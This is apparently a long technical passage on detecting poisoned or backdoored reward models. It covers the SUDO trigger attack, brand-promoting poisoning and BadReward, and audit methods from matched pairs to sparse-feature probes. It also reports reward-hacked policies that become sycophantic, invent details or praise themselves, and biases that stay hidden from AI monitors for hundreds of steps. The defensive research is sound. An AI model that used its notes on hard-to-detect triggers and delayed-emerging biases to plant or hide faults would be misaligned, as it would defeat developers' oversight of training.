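The reference model must be clean, and similar enough to the suspect model that ordinary differences in scoring don't look like an attack. These requirements can conflict, because a reward model trained on the same public data is a close match but may contain the same poison, which would then not show up as a difference. All four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were trained on the same collection of preference data. Comparing them with each other could not have exposed a bias they all shared, so it took human judgements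 to find one. Using several references trained on different data reduces the risk of missing shared poison, as does asking people to judge a sample of the pairs.

Faults that depend on a combination of conditions are the hardest to probe. Suppose a reward model favours a brand only when the user asks about sport, and 5% of the probe's prompts are about sport. A 66-point change on those prompts averages out to 3.3 points over the whole probe. Detecting it would take about 2,600 pairs per model, compared with fewer than ten if every prompt were about sport. If the condition is a secret word instead, brand pairs without the word will look normal, and so will tests of the word on responses that don't mention the brand. The developer has to test the word and the brand together. With 50 names, two tones and 20 kinds of prompt, there are 2,000 combinations, so testing 40 pairs for each would take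 80,000 pairs.

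## Checking score distributions and accuracy by category

Matched pairs can only test a suspicion the developer already has. Ordinary test results can be useful without one, because they contain information that clean accuracy leaves out. Each result includes a margin, the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Clean accuracy records only whether the preferred response scored higher, then averages over every kind of prompt. A developer can instead examine the distribution of margins or calculate accuracy separately for each category.

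### What the size of the margins adds

Rando and Tramèr argue that accuracy doesn't fully capture the strength of their attack, so they also plotted margins. Each point is a test pair, with its margin on the ordinary prompt on the horizontal axis and its margin after they add SUDO on the vertical axis. For unpoisoned models, the two margins have a strong positive correlation because the word changes almost nothing. As the share of poisoned data grows, the correlation turns negative. The pairs with the largest margins in favour of the harmless response on the ordinary prompt then have the largest margins in favour of the harmful response when SUDO is added. The researchers normalised both axes, so the plots don't show whether the triggered margins were unusually large.

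A developer who doesn't know the trigger can look only at margins across the whole test set. The average margin is slightly more sensitive to an attack than accuracy is. Suppose a model's margins follow a bell curve with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives an accuracy of 75%. If an attack reverses every margin on the 1% of pairs that contain the target, the average margin falls by 0.02 and accuracy falls by 0.5 points. With 2,200 pairs, the drop in average margin is 0.63 standard errors and the drop in accuracy is 0.53. Using the average margin would reduce the number of pairs needed by about 27%, which is little help when accuracy requires over 100,000.

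### How Reward Auditor works

Reward Auditor, the method that Zang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how much a reward model's confidence, σ(m), falls when a harmless change alters the text. For each test pair, the method subtracts the confidence after the change from the confidence before it. Two numbers summarise these differences:

effect size = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

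t = effect size × √(number of pairs)

If confidence falls by 0.03 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is 0.3. With 100 pairs, the t-statistic is 3.

The method uses a paired permutation test to decide whether chance could explain the fall. If the change has no systematic effect, a fall of 0.05 is as likely as a rise of 0.05. The test therefore randomly keeps or flips the sign of each difference, recalculates t, and repeats this B times. If c of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). With 999 shuffles, of which 4 match or exceed the real value, p is 0.005. A reward model fails only if the p-value is below the chosen level and the effect size is above a tolerance the user sets.

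The researchers avoided the standard t-test because the differences often don't follow a bell curve. For one type of change, the t-test's p-values had a rank correlation of −0.02 with those from an established test that doesn't assume a bell curve, compared with 0.97 for the permutation test's p-values.

Testing many changes produces false alarms, so Reward Auditor adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. With ten tests and a 5% limit, the ordinary procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.5%, the second smallest with 1%, and so on up to 5%. It finds the largest p-value within its limit, then reports that result and every result with a smaller p-value. The adapted version divides each limit by an estimated probability that the change has no effect. This makes the test more sensitive in groups where real effects are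 common.

Zang and colleagues applied ten changes to the test pairs, five to the prompts and five to the responses, and audited 26 public reward models. The table gives their results on the chat part of RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark. The third column gives the number of models whose confidence fell significantly at the 5% level.

| Change | Applied to | Models affected, of 26 | Largest effect size |
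|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks for emphasis | Prompt | 2 | 0.31 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 | 0.25 |
| Random username at the end | Prompt | 12 | 0.51 |
| Random web link at the end | Prompt | 13 | 0.53 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 | 0.39 |
| Longer text | Responses | 4 | 0.77 |
| Headings and lists | Responses | 9 | 0.91 |
| Synonyms | Responses | 20 | 0.45 |
| Translation | Responses | 22 | 0.74 |
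| Translation with headings and lists | Responses | 11 | 0.70 |

Four models showed no significant fall under any change. Across the benchmark, confidence fell much less on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

The researchers also checked whether these falls matter in training. They chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and trained two policies with each, one in ordinary conditions and one with altered prompts and responses. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk and the win rate of the policy trained on altered text was −0.88. The correlation between the change in the reward model's accuracy and that win rate was only −0.26, which was not significant. Picking models from the two extremes of measured risk makes a strong correlation with risk more likely, so risk's advantage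 over accuracy as a predictor may be smaller than it looks.

### Would Reward Auditor find a poisoned model?

Zang and colleagues did not run the method on a deliberately poisoned model, although Rando and Tramèr had released several. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* made a similar comparison on one of these, the 7B model with 10% poisoned data, and found that SUDO reversed 92.5% of 1,580 rankings that the model had got right.

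Reward Auditor would probably detect such a fault easily if the developer added SUDO to the list of changes. With the bell-curve margins above, a trigger that reverses every margin lowers average confidence from 0.67 to 0.33. The effect size is about 0.7, which fewer than 20 pairs would usually be enough to detect. But none of the ten standard changes contains the trigger, so a reward model that handles typos and synonyms well could still have a backdoor.

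A large effect doesn't prove poisoning either. Translation lowered one public model's confidence by slightly more than the effect size in this example. A random username, which resembles a meaningless trigger, had a significant effect on nearly half the models. A developer who tests many strings for a backdoor should therefore expect some of them to affect a clean model.

The test also detects only falls in confidence. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1, adding headings and lists to the responses raised confidence with an effect size of 0.49, while synonyms lowered it with an effect size of 0.45. The method flagged the synonyms but not the headings and lists, whose effect was larger. Zang and colleagues chose this deliberately because they don't count a rise in confidence as a weakness, but it can be one when a model has been poisoned. If an attacker has made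 a reward model favour a brand, adding that brand to the preferred response raises confidence, which a two-sided test would flag but this method would not.

### Average scores in poisoned image reward models

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, measured how far poisoning moves scores as well as how often it changes the ranking. The reward models they studied score how well a text-to-image generator's output suits the prompt. Their attack, BadReward, makes a reward model favour images with a certain feature, such as blood, when the prompt mentions a certain subject, such as a traffic accident. The poisoned training pairs look normal. Their preferred images contain no visible blood, but the reward model's image encoder represents them much like bloody ones.

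The researchers report two measures on pairs of test images, one with the feature and one without. The reward control rate is a skew rate: the share of pairs in which the image with the feature scores higher. The reward offset degree is the average of σ(score) for images with the feature minus the average for images without it, and can range from −1 to 1. The table shows four of the six targets, with 2% of the training data poisoned. CLIP-RM and ImageReward are two reward model designs.

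| Subject and feature | CLIP-RM offset | CLIP-RM control rate | ImageReward offset | ImageReward control rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, blood | −0.163 → 0.523 | 0.258 → 0.976 | −0.121 → 0.379 | 0.078 → 0.898 |
| CEO, bald | 0.027 → 0.555 | 0.492 → 0.953 | −0.024 → 0.445 | 0.349 → 0.945 |
| Fruit, strawberry | 0.034 → 0.601 | 0.555 → 1.000 | 0.005 → 0.640 | 0.523 → 0.984 |
| Cat, anime style | −0.011 → 0.277 | 0.453 → 0.914 | −0.038 → 0.205 | 0.382 → 0.883 |

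The clean models penalized blood, and poisoning overcame this. The control rates after poisoning were all high, but the offsets varied by a factor of three. As the poisoned share for the strawberry target increased, the offset peaked at about 0.6 with 1.5% of the data poisoned, while the control rate kept rising towards 1.

The offset applies the sigmoid to each score separately, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores changes the offset. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give an offset of 0.23, while scores of 6 and 5 give 0.004, although the margin is 1 in both cases. Comparing average margins avoids this problem.

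### Screening training pairs is a different task

Duan and colleagues also tested six detectors, which look for poisoned pairs in the training data and don't examine finished reward models. Two of them use scores from a reward model trained on clean data. One flags pairs whose preferred image scores low, and the other flags pairs with a low margin. Their AUROCs were 0.657 and 0.670. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

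Both detectors caught few poisoned pairs, even though those figures look moderately good. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean pairs by mistake, the first caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs and the second caught 4.5%, slightly fewer than random flagging would. In a dataset with 45,000 clean pairs and 900 poisoned ones, the better of the two would discard 2,250 clean pairs to remove 77 poisoned ones. The best of the other detectors, which looks for unusual image encodings, caught 23.8%. This may be partly because different image generators produced the poisoned and clean images.

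AUROC can be fairly high even when detection is poor, because it measures the whole ranking, while a filter removes only the most suspicious examples. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* found the same problem in image classifiers. In that 2026 study, one method had a higher AUROC than another (0.959 against 0.951) but retrieved only about half as many poisoned examples.

A loss filter also has to remove examples from the correct end of the ranking. Wang and colleagues removed the pairs with the highest loss, but in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned examples had lower loss than clean ones. Using high loss to detect poisoned examples gave AUROCs between 0 and 0.03, so using low loss would have separated them from clean examples almost perfectly.

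A developer who downloads a finished reward model usually has no training pairs to screen. Even when these detectors fail, the fault can be easy to measure in the finished model. The poisoned CLIP-RM preferred the bloody image in 97.6% of accident pairs, which any test on that subject would reveal.

### When one category falls and another holds

Accuracy by category can expose an attack on a whole kind of request. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety. They then used features inside the original reward model that were linked to safety to choose a small share of pairs, flipped the labels of those pairs, and trained new models. For comparison, they also flipped pairs chosen at random and pairs whose two responses the original model had scored very differently. The table shows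 accuracy in the Safety and Chat categories of RewardBench.

| Labels flipped | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 | 94.86 | 89.11 |
| 0.5%, by safety features | 83.11 | 89.11 | 86.89 | 90.78 |
| 5%, by safety features | 71.76 | 91.34 | 75.14 | 90.50 |
| 5%, at random | 92.84 | 84.08 | 93.92 | 84.64 |
| 5%, by score gap | 77.70 | 57.54 | 81.08 | 54.47 |

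When 5% of labels were flipped based on safety features, Safety accuracy fell by about 20 points in both models, while Chat accuracy rose slightly. The rise could be chance, because Chat has only 358 pairs and two equally good models could easily differ by 4 points. The fall in Safety accuracy is far larger than chance would explain. Even with only 0.5% of labels flipped, the 1B model's Safety accuracy fell by 9 points, which is more than five standard errors.

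This experiment comes closest to the missing leaderboard comparison of poisoned and clean models, although it covers only two of RewardBench's categories. If the other categories stayed the same, the 1B model's overall score would fall by about 4 points, and the developer could use the category scores to see where to look.

The category whose score falls furthest isn't always the one the attacker tampered with. When Shi and colleagues flipped pairs in safety training data, selecting them by score gap, the Chat score fell by more than 30 points and the Safety score by about 14. A low category score is also hard to interpret without a reference model for comparison. ArmoRM scored 20 points lower on Chat Hard than on Chat even without an attack.

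### How large a slice needs to be

The attack on safety was easy to see because it affected much of a category with 740 pairs. Detecting an attack on a narrower target requires a narrower slice, which contains fewer pairs. Suppose a slice has 100 pairs and a clean model gets 74% of them right. By the power formula used earlier, a second model's accuracy would have to differ by about 17 points for a test to tell the two apart reliably, or closer to 19 if the calculation allows for the larger sampling error at lower accuracy.

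If the target makes up only a tenth of the slice, a fault as large as the one SUDO caused lowers the slice's accuracy by 4.6 points. Comparing two models on 100 pairs each has about an 11% chance of detecting that drop. Reliable detection would take roughly 1,500 pairs per model in that slice alone.

Slicing still helps when it puts the target pairs in the same slice. For example, a test set of 2,200 pairs might have 22 target pairs, all in one slice of 220. The target pairs make up 1% of the whole set but 10% of the slice, so the drop in accuracy is ten times as large in the slice. The standard error grows only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Power therefore rises from 6% to about 19%, the same increase the developer would get from a test set ten times as large with the same mix of pairs.

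Testing many slices again raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent slices and a 5% significance level for each, two equally good models have a 64% chance of differing significantly in at least one. Dividing the 5% by 20 solves this, but raises the smallest detectable difference in a slice of 100 pairs from 17 points to about 24. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict when several slices show a fault, but almost as strict when only one does.

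The developer must also choose categories that separate prompts containing the trigger from the rest. A trigger word can appear in prompts on any topic, so grouping prompts by topic spreads its effect across every group. Grouping by first word would have isolated the "How" questions in the length attack by Wang and colleagues, but a developer has little reason to choose that grouping over hundreds of others.

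### Which shapes in the scores would be informative

A developer could also plot a histogram of the scores and look for anomalies such as outliers, a second peak or a shifted average, but poisoning may not visibly cause any of these.

Outliers appear only if the attack creates extreme scores, and a modest bonus can be enough to change the policy's behavior. The formula for ideal training implies that a policy that mentions a brand in 1 of 1,000 responses will mention it in half of them if b/λ is about 6.9. With λ = 0.1, the bonus b need only be 0.69, less than half the standard deviation of the margins in the example. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends looking during training for responses with unusually high reward but weak support from independent checks. Here the independent checks would matter more than the size of the reward, since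 the brand's score would look ordinary.

A second peak appears only if the two groups of margins are far apart. Two bell curves with the same standard deviation, mixed equally, merge into a single peak unless their averages differ by more than two standard deviations. In the example, reversing the target margins moves their average from 1.0 to −1.0, only 1.3 standard deviations, so no second peak would appear even if half the test pairs contained the target. When 1% of the pairs contain it, the target contributes about 11 margins below −1.0, and ordinary mistakes contribute about 200.

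A clean reward model's raw scores can have several peaks, because it may score different subjects at different levels. Zang and colleagues also measured confidence differences in 26 public models. For nearly all of the models, these differences departed significantly from a bell curve under several of the ten changes.

A shifted average margin is the most dependable sign of poisoning, if the developer measures it on target pairs and knows what a clean model would score. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned the preference data for models that handle images and text, then trained them on it with DPO. The most effective choice of poisoned pairs brought the average margin on the target close to zero after two passes through the data, while pairs chosen at random lowered it less. An average near zero is suspicious only if a clean model's average is higher, because a hard set of questions can also produce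 a low average.

When the target is unknown, the most promising plot shows how much the suspect model's margin differs from a reference model's on each pair. In the example with 22 target pairs among 2,200, about 11 target margins would fall by more than 2 points. If the two models otherwise differed only randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.3, almost no ordinary margin would fall that far, and the developer could read the 11 pairs and see what they had in common. Separately trained models differ much more. If they disagree on 15% of rankings, as retrained models did in the study by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, the standard deviation in this example is about 0.9, and around 25 ordinary margins would fall just as far by chance. The plot is therefore most useful for comparing a reward model before and after a small update, and it can reveal the target only if the test set contains it.

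## Optimizing briefly against the reward model before training

The checks so far all score responses that someone chose in advance. A developer can instead run a search for responses the reward model scores highly, then read the top-scoring ones. If the reward model gives a bonus to a brand, the brand should appear in these responses more often than it should, even if nobody thought to test for it. If the developer does this before the real training run, the fault shows up in outputs they were going to throw away.

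Best-of-N sampling takes the least compute of the search methods because it needs no training. A short reinforcement learning run on a throwaway policy searches further, because each update makes high-scoring responses more common and the next samples come from the updated policy. A direct search tests pieces of text on the reward model without using a policy.

Optimizing policies against reward models can reveal differences that accuracy scores miss. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies against two reward models matched for accuracy, neither of which checked facts. One rewarded confident detail, and in 97 to 100% of test questions its policies invented details about things that don't exist. The other rewarded appearing diligent, and its policies dodged 67 to 98% of factual questions. Nobody had poisoned these reward models, but the same kind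 of optimization could expose an implanted preference.

### The chance of meeting the target

The reward model can only pick a response that the policy writes. The earlier reasoning about prompts missing from a benchmark applies to responses too. If the target appears in a share s of the policy's responses to a prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent samples is

1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

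| Share of responses with the target | Chance in 32 samples | Chance in 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 27% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% |

A sampled response is selected only if it has the highest score. Suppose the scores of 32 responses to a prompt follow a bell curve, and one response gets a bonus. Without the bonus, it would score highest 3% of the time. A bonus of one standard deviation raises that to 17%, a bonus of two raises it to 48%, and a bonus of three raises it to 80%.

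The developer can make up for a rare target by using many prompts. With 1,000 prompts and 32 samples each, a brand that appears in 0.1% of responses turns up about 32 times. If the reward model gave the brand no bonus, it would appear among the 1,000 winners about once. A bonus of two standard deviations would put it there about 15 times, which the developer could detect by comparing word counts in the winners with those in all the samples. A bonus of two-thirds of a standard deviation would give only about three wins, too few to stand out among thousands of other words. But the earlier calculation with λ = 0.1 showed that full training with a weak penalty can turn a bonus of about that size into a brand mention in half of all responses.

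In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) derived a limit containing the same term. If two reward models differ only in the true quality of their top-scoring share δ of responses, the average quality of their best-of-N winners can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ times the full range of quality. A fault confined to the top 0.1% therefore has almost no effect until N approaches 1,000. But best-of-N concentrates on the region that average accuracy neglects. At N = 64, about half the winners come from the top 1% of scores. In one of the simulations, a reward model with 83% ranking accuracy still picked worse responses once N grew large enough.

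One set of 256 samples is enough to calculate the result for every N up to 256, so a developer can plot quality against N without sampling again. The plot requires a measure of true quality, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Gui and colleagues also proved that a curve still rising at the largest N tested may fall later. With one type of simulated error, quality kept rising up to N = 512, although their theorem implies that it eventually falls.

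### Three rounds of best-of-32

Baumgärtner and colleagues designed their experiment to measure their brand attacks, but it also tests this audit. They first fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 XXL on preferred replies. Then, for each training prompt, they sampled 32 replies, kept the one the poisoned reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the language model on the kept replies. They did this three times. They counted an attack as successful if replies with the chosen name and tone became more common over the rounds and made up at least 10% of replies after the third.

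By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Nine of the twelve attacks that promoted praise ended with that praise in more than 95% of replies, often where it was irrelevant to the question. Attacks that promoted criticism reached 75% at most. Fourteen attacks had passed the 10% mark after one round, 17 after two and 18 after three, so stopping after the first round would have missed four of the eventual successes.

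The table shows six of the attacks. The third column gives the share of pairs in which the poisoned reward model scored the doctored reply above the original preferred one. The remaining columns give the share of replies with the wanted content.

| Attack | Dataset | Reward model's preference | Before round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise refugees | HH-RLHF | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
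| Criticise Planned Parenthood | HH-RLHF | 91.9% | 2.4% | 10.9% | 43.2% | 75.2% |
| Criticise Coca-Cola | HH-RLHF | 71.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Criticise Pfizer | HH-RLHF | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Praise Coca-Cola | SHP | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Criticise Shell | SHP | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

The last two rows are the worrying ones for an auditor because both reward models strongly favoured the doctored replies in direct tests, yet after three rounds of optimization, praise of Coca-Cola was only slightly more common and criticism of Shell was rarer.

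Baumgärtner and colleagues found that every attack succeeded if the wanted content made up more than 5.3% of replies before the first round. Except for the criticism of Coca-Cola in the table, attacks succeeded only if the reward model favoured the doctored reply in at least 82.8% of pairs. Reaching that rate did not guarantee success, since three of the six failed attacks had rates between 87% and 94%.

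The second threshold is high because beating 31 rivals is harder than beating one. Under the bell-curve assumption, a response that beats a typical rival 82.8% of the time comes first out of 32 about 26% of the time, rising to about 60% for a response that beats a typical rival 95% of the time.

The 5.3% figure probably describes the top-ranked of 32 replies rather than a random sample. On HH-RLHF, for example, praise of Shell stands at 13.9% before the first round, although only 2.3% of the replies used for fine-tuning were doctored. If 5.3% is the rate among top-ranked replies, the policy may have written the wanted content in as few as 0.17% of its replies, assuming such a reply always ranked first when it appeared.

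The fault was also easier to surface in this experiment than it would be in many audits, because the language model had learned from doctored replies, which made up 2.3% of its fine-tuning data on HH-RLHF and 5.1% on SHP. A developer who tests a downloaded reward model with a clean policy lacks this advantage. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need to choose a name that the clean language model already mentions fairly often.

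A clean reward model also scored the same replies. After the initial fine-tuning and after the first round, it seldom chose replies with the content the attacker wanted, even though such replies were available and the poisoned model chose them. It chose them often only once most replies contained the name. A developer with a reference model can therefore score one set of samples with both models and compare which names appear in the replies each model ranks highest. Even unpoisoned reward models often choose different replies, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of poisoning and the comparison needs many prompts.

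### When the target is a word in the prompt

Taking more samples per prompt doesn't help with a trigger such as SUDO, which has to be in the prompt itself.

In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the attacker had already put SUDO into the prompts. Rando and Tramèr used PPO to train policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters, reusing the poisoned prompts. They then gave each policy 224 test prompts, with and without SUDO, and used a clean reward model to score how harmless the responses were.

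With 3% of the data poisoned, one pass through the training prompts produced no universal backdoor, meaning one that works on every kind of harmful request. After two passes the backdoor appeared, but it was weaker than the one that 5% poisoning produced in a single pass. Limiting the poison to prompts about murder made the attack work at 3% in one pass, but mainly on requests about murder.

The policies that showed no backdoor had learned from badly compromised reward models. At 4% poisoning, the 7B reward model got 30.4% of SUDO pairs right, close to the 28.2% at 5%. Of these two rates, only 5% was enough for the universal backdoor to reach the policy in one pass. Rando and Tramèr suggest that heavier poisoning helps partly because training then includes more triggered prompts, which give the policy more chances to learn that harmful responses earn a high reward.

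On prompts without SUDO, the average harmlessness score stayed normal at every level of poisoning. A developer who read only those responses would have seen no sign of the backdoor, even in policies where it worked well. An auditor whose training prompts lacked SUDO wouldn't produce the backdoor at all.

A short run with no strange output is therefore evidence only that one policy, on one set of prompts, did not learn to exploit a fault in the time allowed. The reward model may still be poisoned. Strange output doesn't prove poisoning either, since even the unpoisoned policies answered some harmful requests with "Sorry, what?", and Rando and Tramèr warn that their training process could easily degenerate.

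### How many training steps a bias can stay hidden

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured the delay directly in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In rubric-based training, a language model judge scores each response against written criteria. The researchers kept that score, which runs from 0 to 1, as a measure of quality. They then had a second judge add a large bonus of 0.5 whenever a response showed a chosen habit.

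The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Each of the eight runs rewarded one habit. They considered the habit to have emerged at the first step where the biased score had diverged from the ordinary one and the habit was common among high-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of cut-offs for these two conditions and used the step that came up most often.

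| Task | Habit that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which it emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm, reassuring endings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | A stock closing phrase, "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Words related to "empower" | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Praising its own answer | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Praising its own answer | 0.53 | 478 |
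| VerInstruct | Warm, reassuring endings | not given | never |
| HealthBench | A fixed layout | not given | never |

A 100-step audit would have caught two of the eight biases, and a 200-step audit three. The researchers think the last two never emerged because the policy rarely showed those behaviors on those tasks, which is the problem the sampling formula describes.

The odds ratio compares how common the habit was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Within each task, habits with lower odds ratios took longer to emerge, probably because training for quality discouraged them while the bonus encouraged them. An attacker could exploit this delay by choosing a target that good responses rarely contain.

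A larger bonus helped only somewhat. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 made the "feel free" habit appear at step 70 instead of step 133, but the three-part layout moved only from step 316 to step 262.

### Who notices the change

Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested whether AI monitors could find the six biases that emerged. The monitors saw no record of the bonus or the ordinary quality score. Six AI agents could choose which training steps to inspect, run code on the responses and investigate suspected biases. When results were averaged over repeated trials, all six agents found all six biases, although general-purpose coding agents sometimes flagged nothing in an individual trial. The most accurate agent, a purpose-built one called RHDA, dated the biases with an average error of 20 steps from the reference and cost about five cents per run.

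Two simpler monitors read three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, along with the policy's written reasoning. Both missed all three HealthBench biases, even though one also saw the combined score. A polite closing line looks harmless in any single response and becomes suspicious only when a comparison with earlier steps shows that it has spread.

These results don't measure how often the agents raise false alarms, because a bias had emerged in every run tested. An agent that always raised the alarm would also have found six out of six. The agents also sometimes misdescribed the fault. RHDA noticed the "feel free" endings but labelled the problem as excessive length in one version and self-praise in another.

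The researchers recommend that human auditors pick a suspicious pattern in the latest high-scoring responses, count how often it appears at widely spaced earlier steps to find where it becomes more common, and read more closely around that point. Comparing only the first and last steps can show that something changed but not when.

### Trying every one-token response

A direct search for high-scoring responses doesn't depend on what a policy happens to write. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model's vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the base model, which is few enough to score them all and find the highest-scoring one-token answer to this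 prompt.

The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. A 2-billion-parameter model ranked words such as "love" and "wonder" near the top, along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012. A 3-billion-parameter model ranked "freedom" first. The smaller model's lowest-ranked entries were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the larger model's included many fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, possibly because such words often appear in rejected training responses.

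Christian and colleagues also had the models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts taken from Wikipedia. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another, ArmoRM, chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. These leaderboard models have no known poisoning, so an odd winner, such as a soft drink, is not enough to show an attack. Scoring a list of names like this is still a quick way to choose which ones to test with matched pairs.

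The exhaustive method quickly becomes impractical as responses get longer. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token responses, and many brand names take more than one token. For longer text, Christian and colleagues started from any string and repeatedly swapped tokens, using the reward model's gradients to estimate which changes would raise the score. On the original question, "LOVE" alone scored 4.6 with the 2-billion-parameter model, while the search found "** LIFE.", which scored 9.4. Longer searches produced ungrammatical mixtures of compliments, symbols and emoji. These strings expose real faults in the reward model, but a policy held close to ordinary language would be unlikely to write them, and they can keep the search from turning up a believable sentence that contains the attacker's target.

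### Training a policy to find faults

A throwaway policy can keep the search closer to readable text. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a policy that learns, through reinforcement learning, to write responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. Subtracting the second model's score helps filter out responses that are simply good. If the second model is clean, this search should find responses such as an otherwise poor answer that mentions a favoured brand.

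Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, also train a separate policy, called the Hacker, to exploit a frozen reward model before the real training begins. A penalty keeps its writing close to the starting model's. They look for ordinary faults, which are not hard to bring out. After standard PPO training, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to users who disagreed with it 67.6% of the time, up from 34.1%. In another test, PPO training lengthened the average response from 142 to 341 tokens.

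Their comparison also shows a weakness of relying on a second reward model. A defence based on disagreement between reward models reduced the rate of giving in only to 47.6%, while their own method reduced it to 36.4%. Beigi and colleagues attribute the gap to biases that both reward models had learned from the same training data. A search that relies on a second reward model would miss poison in shared training data for the same reason. Their own method trains a classifier, the Auditor, on the internal activations of the reward model under test, so it doesn't need a second one. The Hacker earns extra reward for responses that the Auditor fails to flag.

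## Looking inside the reward model

Most of the checks so far use only the reward model's scores. A developer with the model's weights can also examine the calculations that produce those scores. If poisoning leaves a recognisable pattern in those calculations, an auditor might detect it without first collecting many responses that reveal the fault.

### Activations, probes and sparse features

A reward model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, its hidden activations. Llama 2 7B, the base of several poisoned models described earlier, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The scoring layer takes the last token's final activations, h, multiplies them by learned weights, w, and adds a constant:

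score = w · h + b

A linear probe does the same kind of calculation to test whether activations contain information about a difference between texts. A researcher collects activations from two labelled groups, such as prompts with and without SUDO, and fits weights that separate the groups. If the probe also separates new texts, the activations contain that information, but the reward model may not use it when scoring a response.

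Single activations are hard to interpret because each one usually helps to represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites h as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given token:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction, a fixed list of 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild h accurately with few active features. To learn what a feature represents, researchers read the texts in which it is most active.

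*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) combines the two equations, so each feature contributes zᵢ × (w · dᵢ) to the score. Suppose a feature is active when a response mentions a brand, and w · dᵢ is 0.4. If the feature has strength 3 in one response and 0 in the other, it adds 1.2 to the margin. An auditor could therefore look for features that raise the score but have nothing to do with quality.

This arithmetic works only for the final activations, because at an earlier layer it leaves out the effect of later layers. A component's direct contribution can also be a poor measure of its causal effect, as Nadaf found in two public reward models, an older Skywork model and ArmoRM. Each has 64 main components, two per layer. For one response pair in each of three categories, Nadaf ranked the components by their direct contribution to the margin, and again by how much the score changed when a component's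 activations were replaced with those from the other response. The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

In one Skywork pair, a component in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing its activations had almost no effect. Replacing the activations of a component in the first layer changed the score by 30.3 points, because every later layer depends on it. Three pairs per model are a small sample, and Nadaf tested whole components, not sparse features. Still, the result is a good reason to confirm a suspicious feature by suppressing it, running the rest of the model and measuring the new score.

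### The trace of a known trigger

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes such an intervention on Rando and Tramèr's 7B reward model, which was trained with 10% poisoned data. The researchers used the 1,580 Anthropic HH test pairs that the model ranked correctly without the SUDO trigger and wrongly with it.

For each response, the researchers took the activations at layer 12, converted them into 16,384 sparse features and averaged each feature over the response. They then calculated how much each average differed between the two responses in a pair. They trained a small neural network on 70% of the examples to tell pairs with SUDO from the same kind of pairs without it. The table shows its accuracy on the remaining 30% and the results of three alternatives that did not use sparse features. Random guessing would score about 50%.

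| Input | Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | Small neural network | 92.7% | 0.982 |
| Raw activations | Small neural network | 54.3% | 0.611 |
| Raw activations | Linear probe | 53.3% | 0.593 |
| Main directions of variation in the raw activations | Small neural network | 34.5% | 0.327 |

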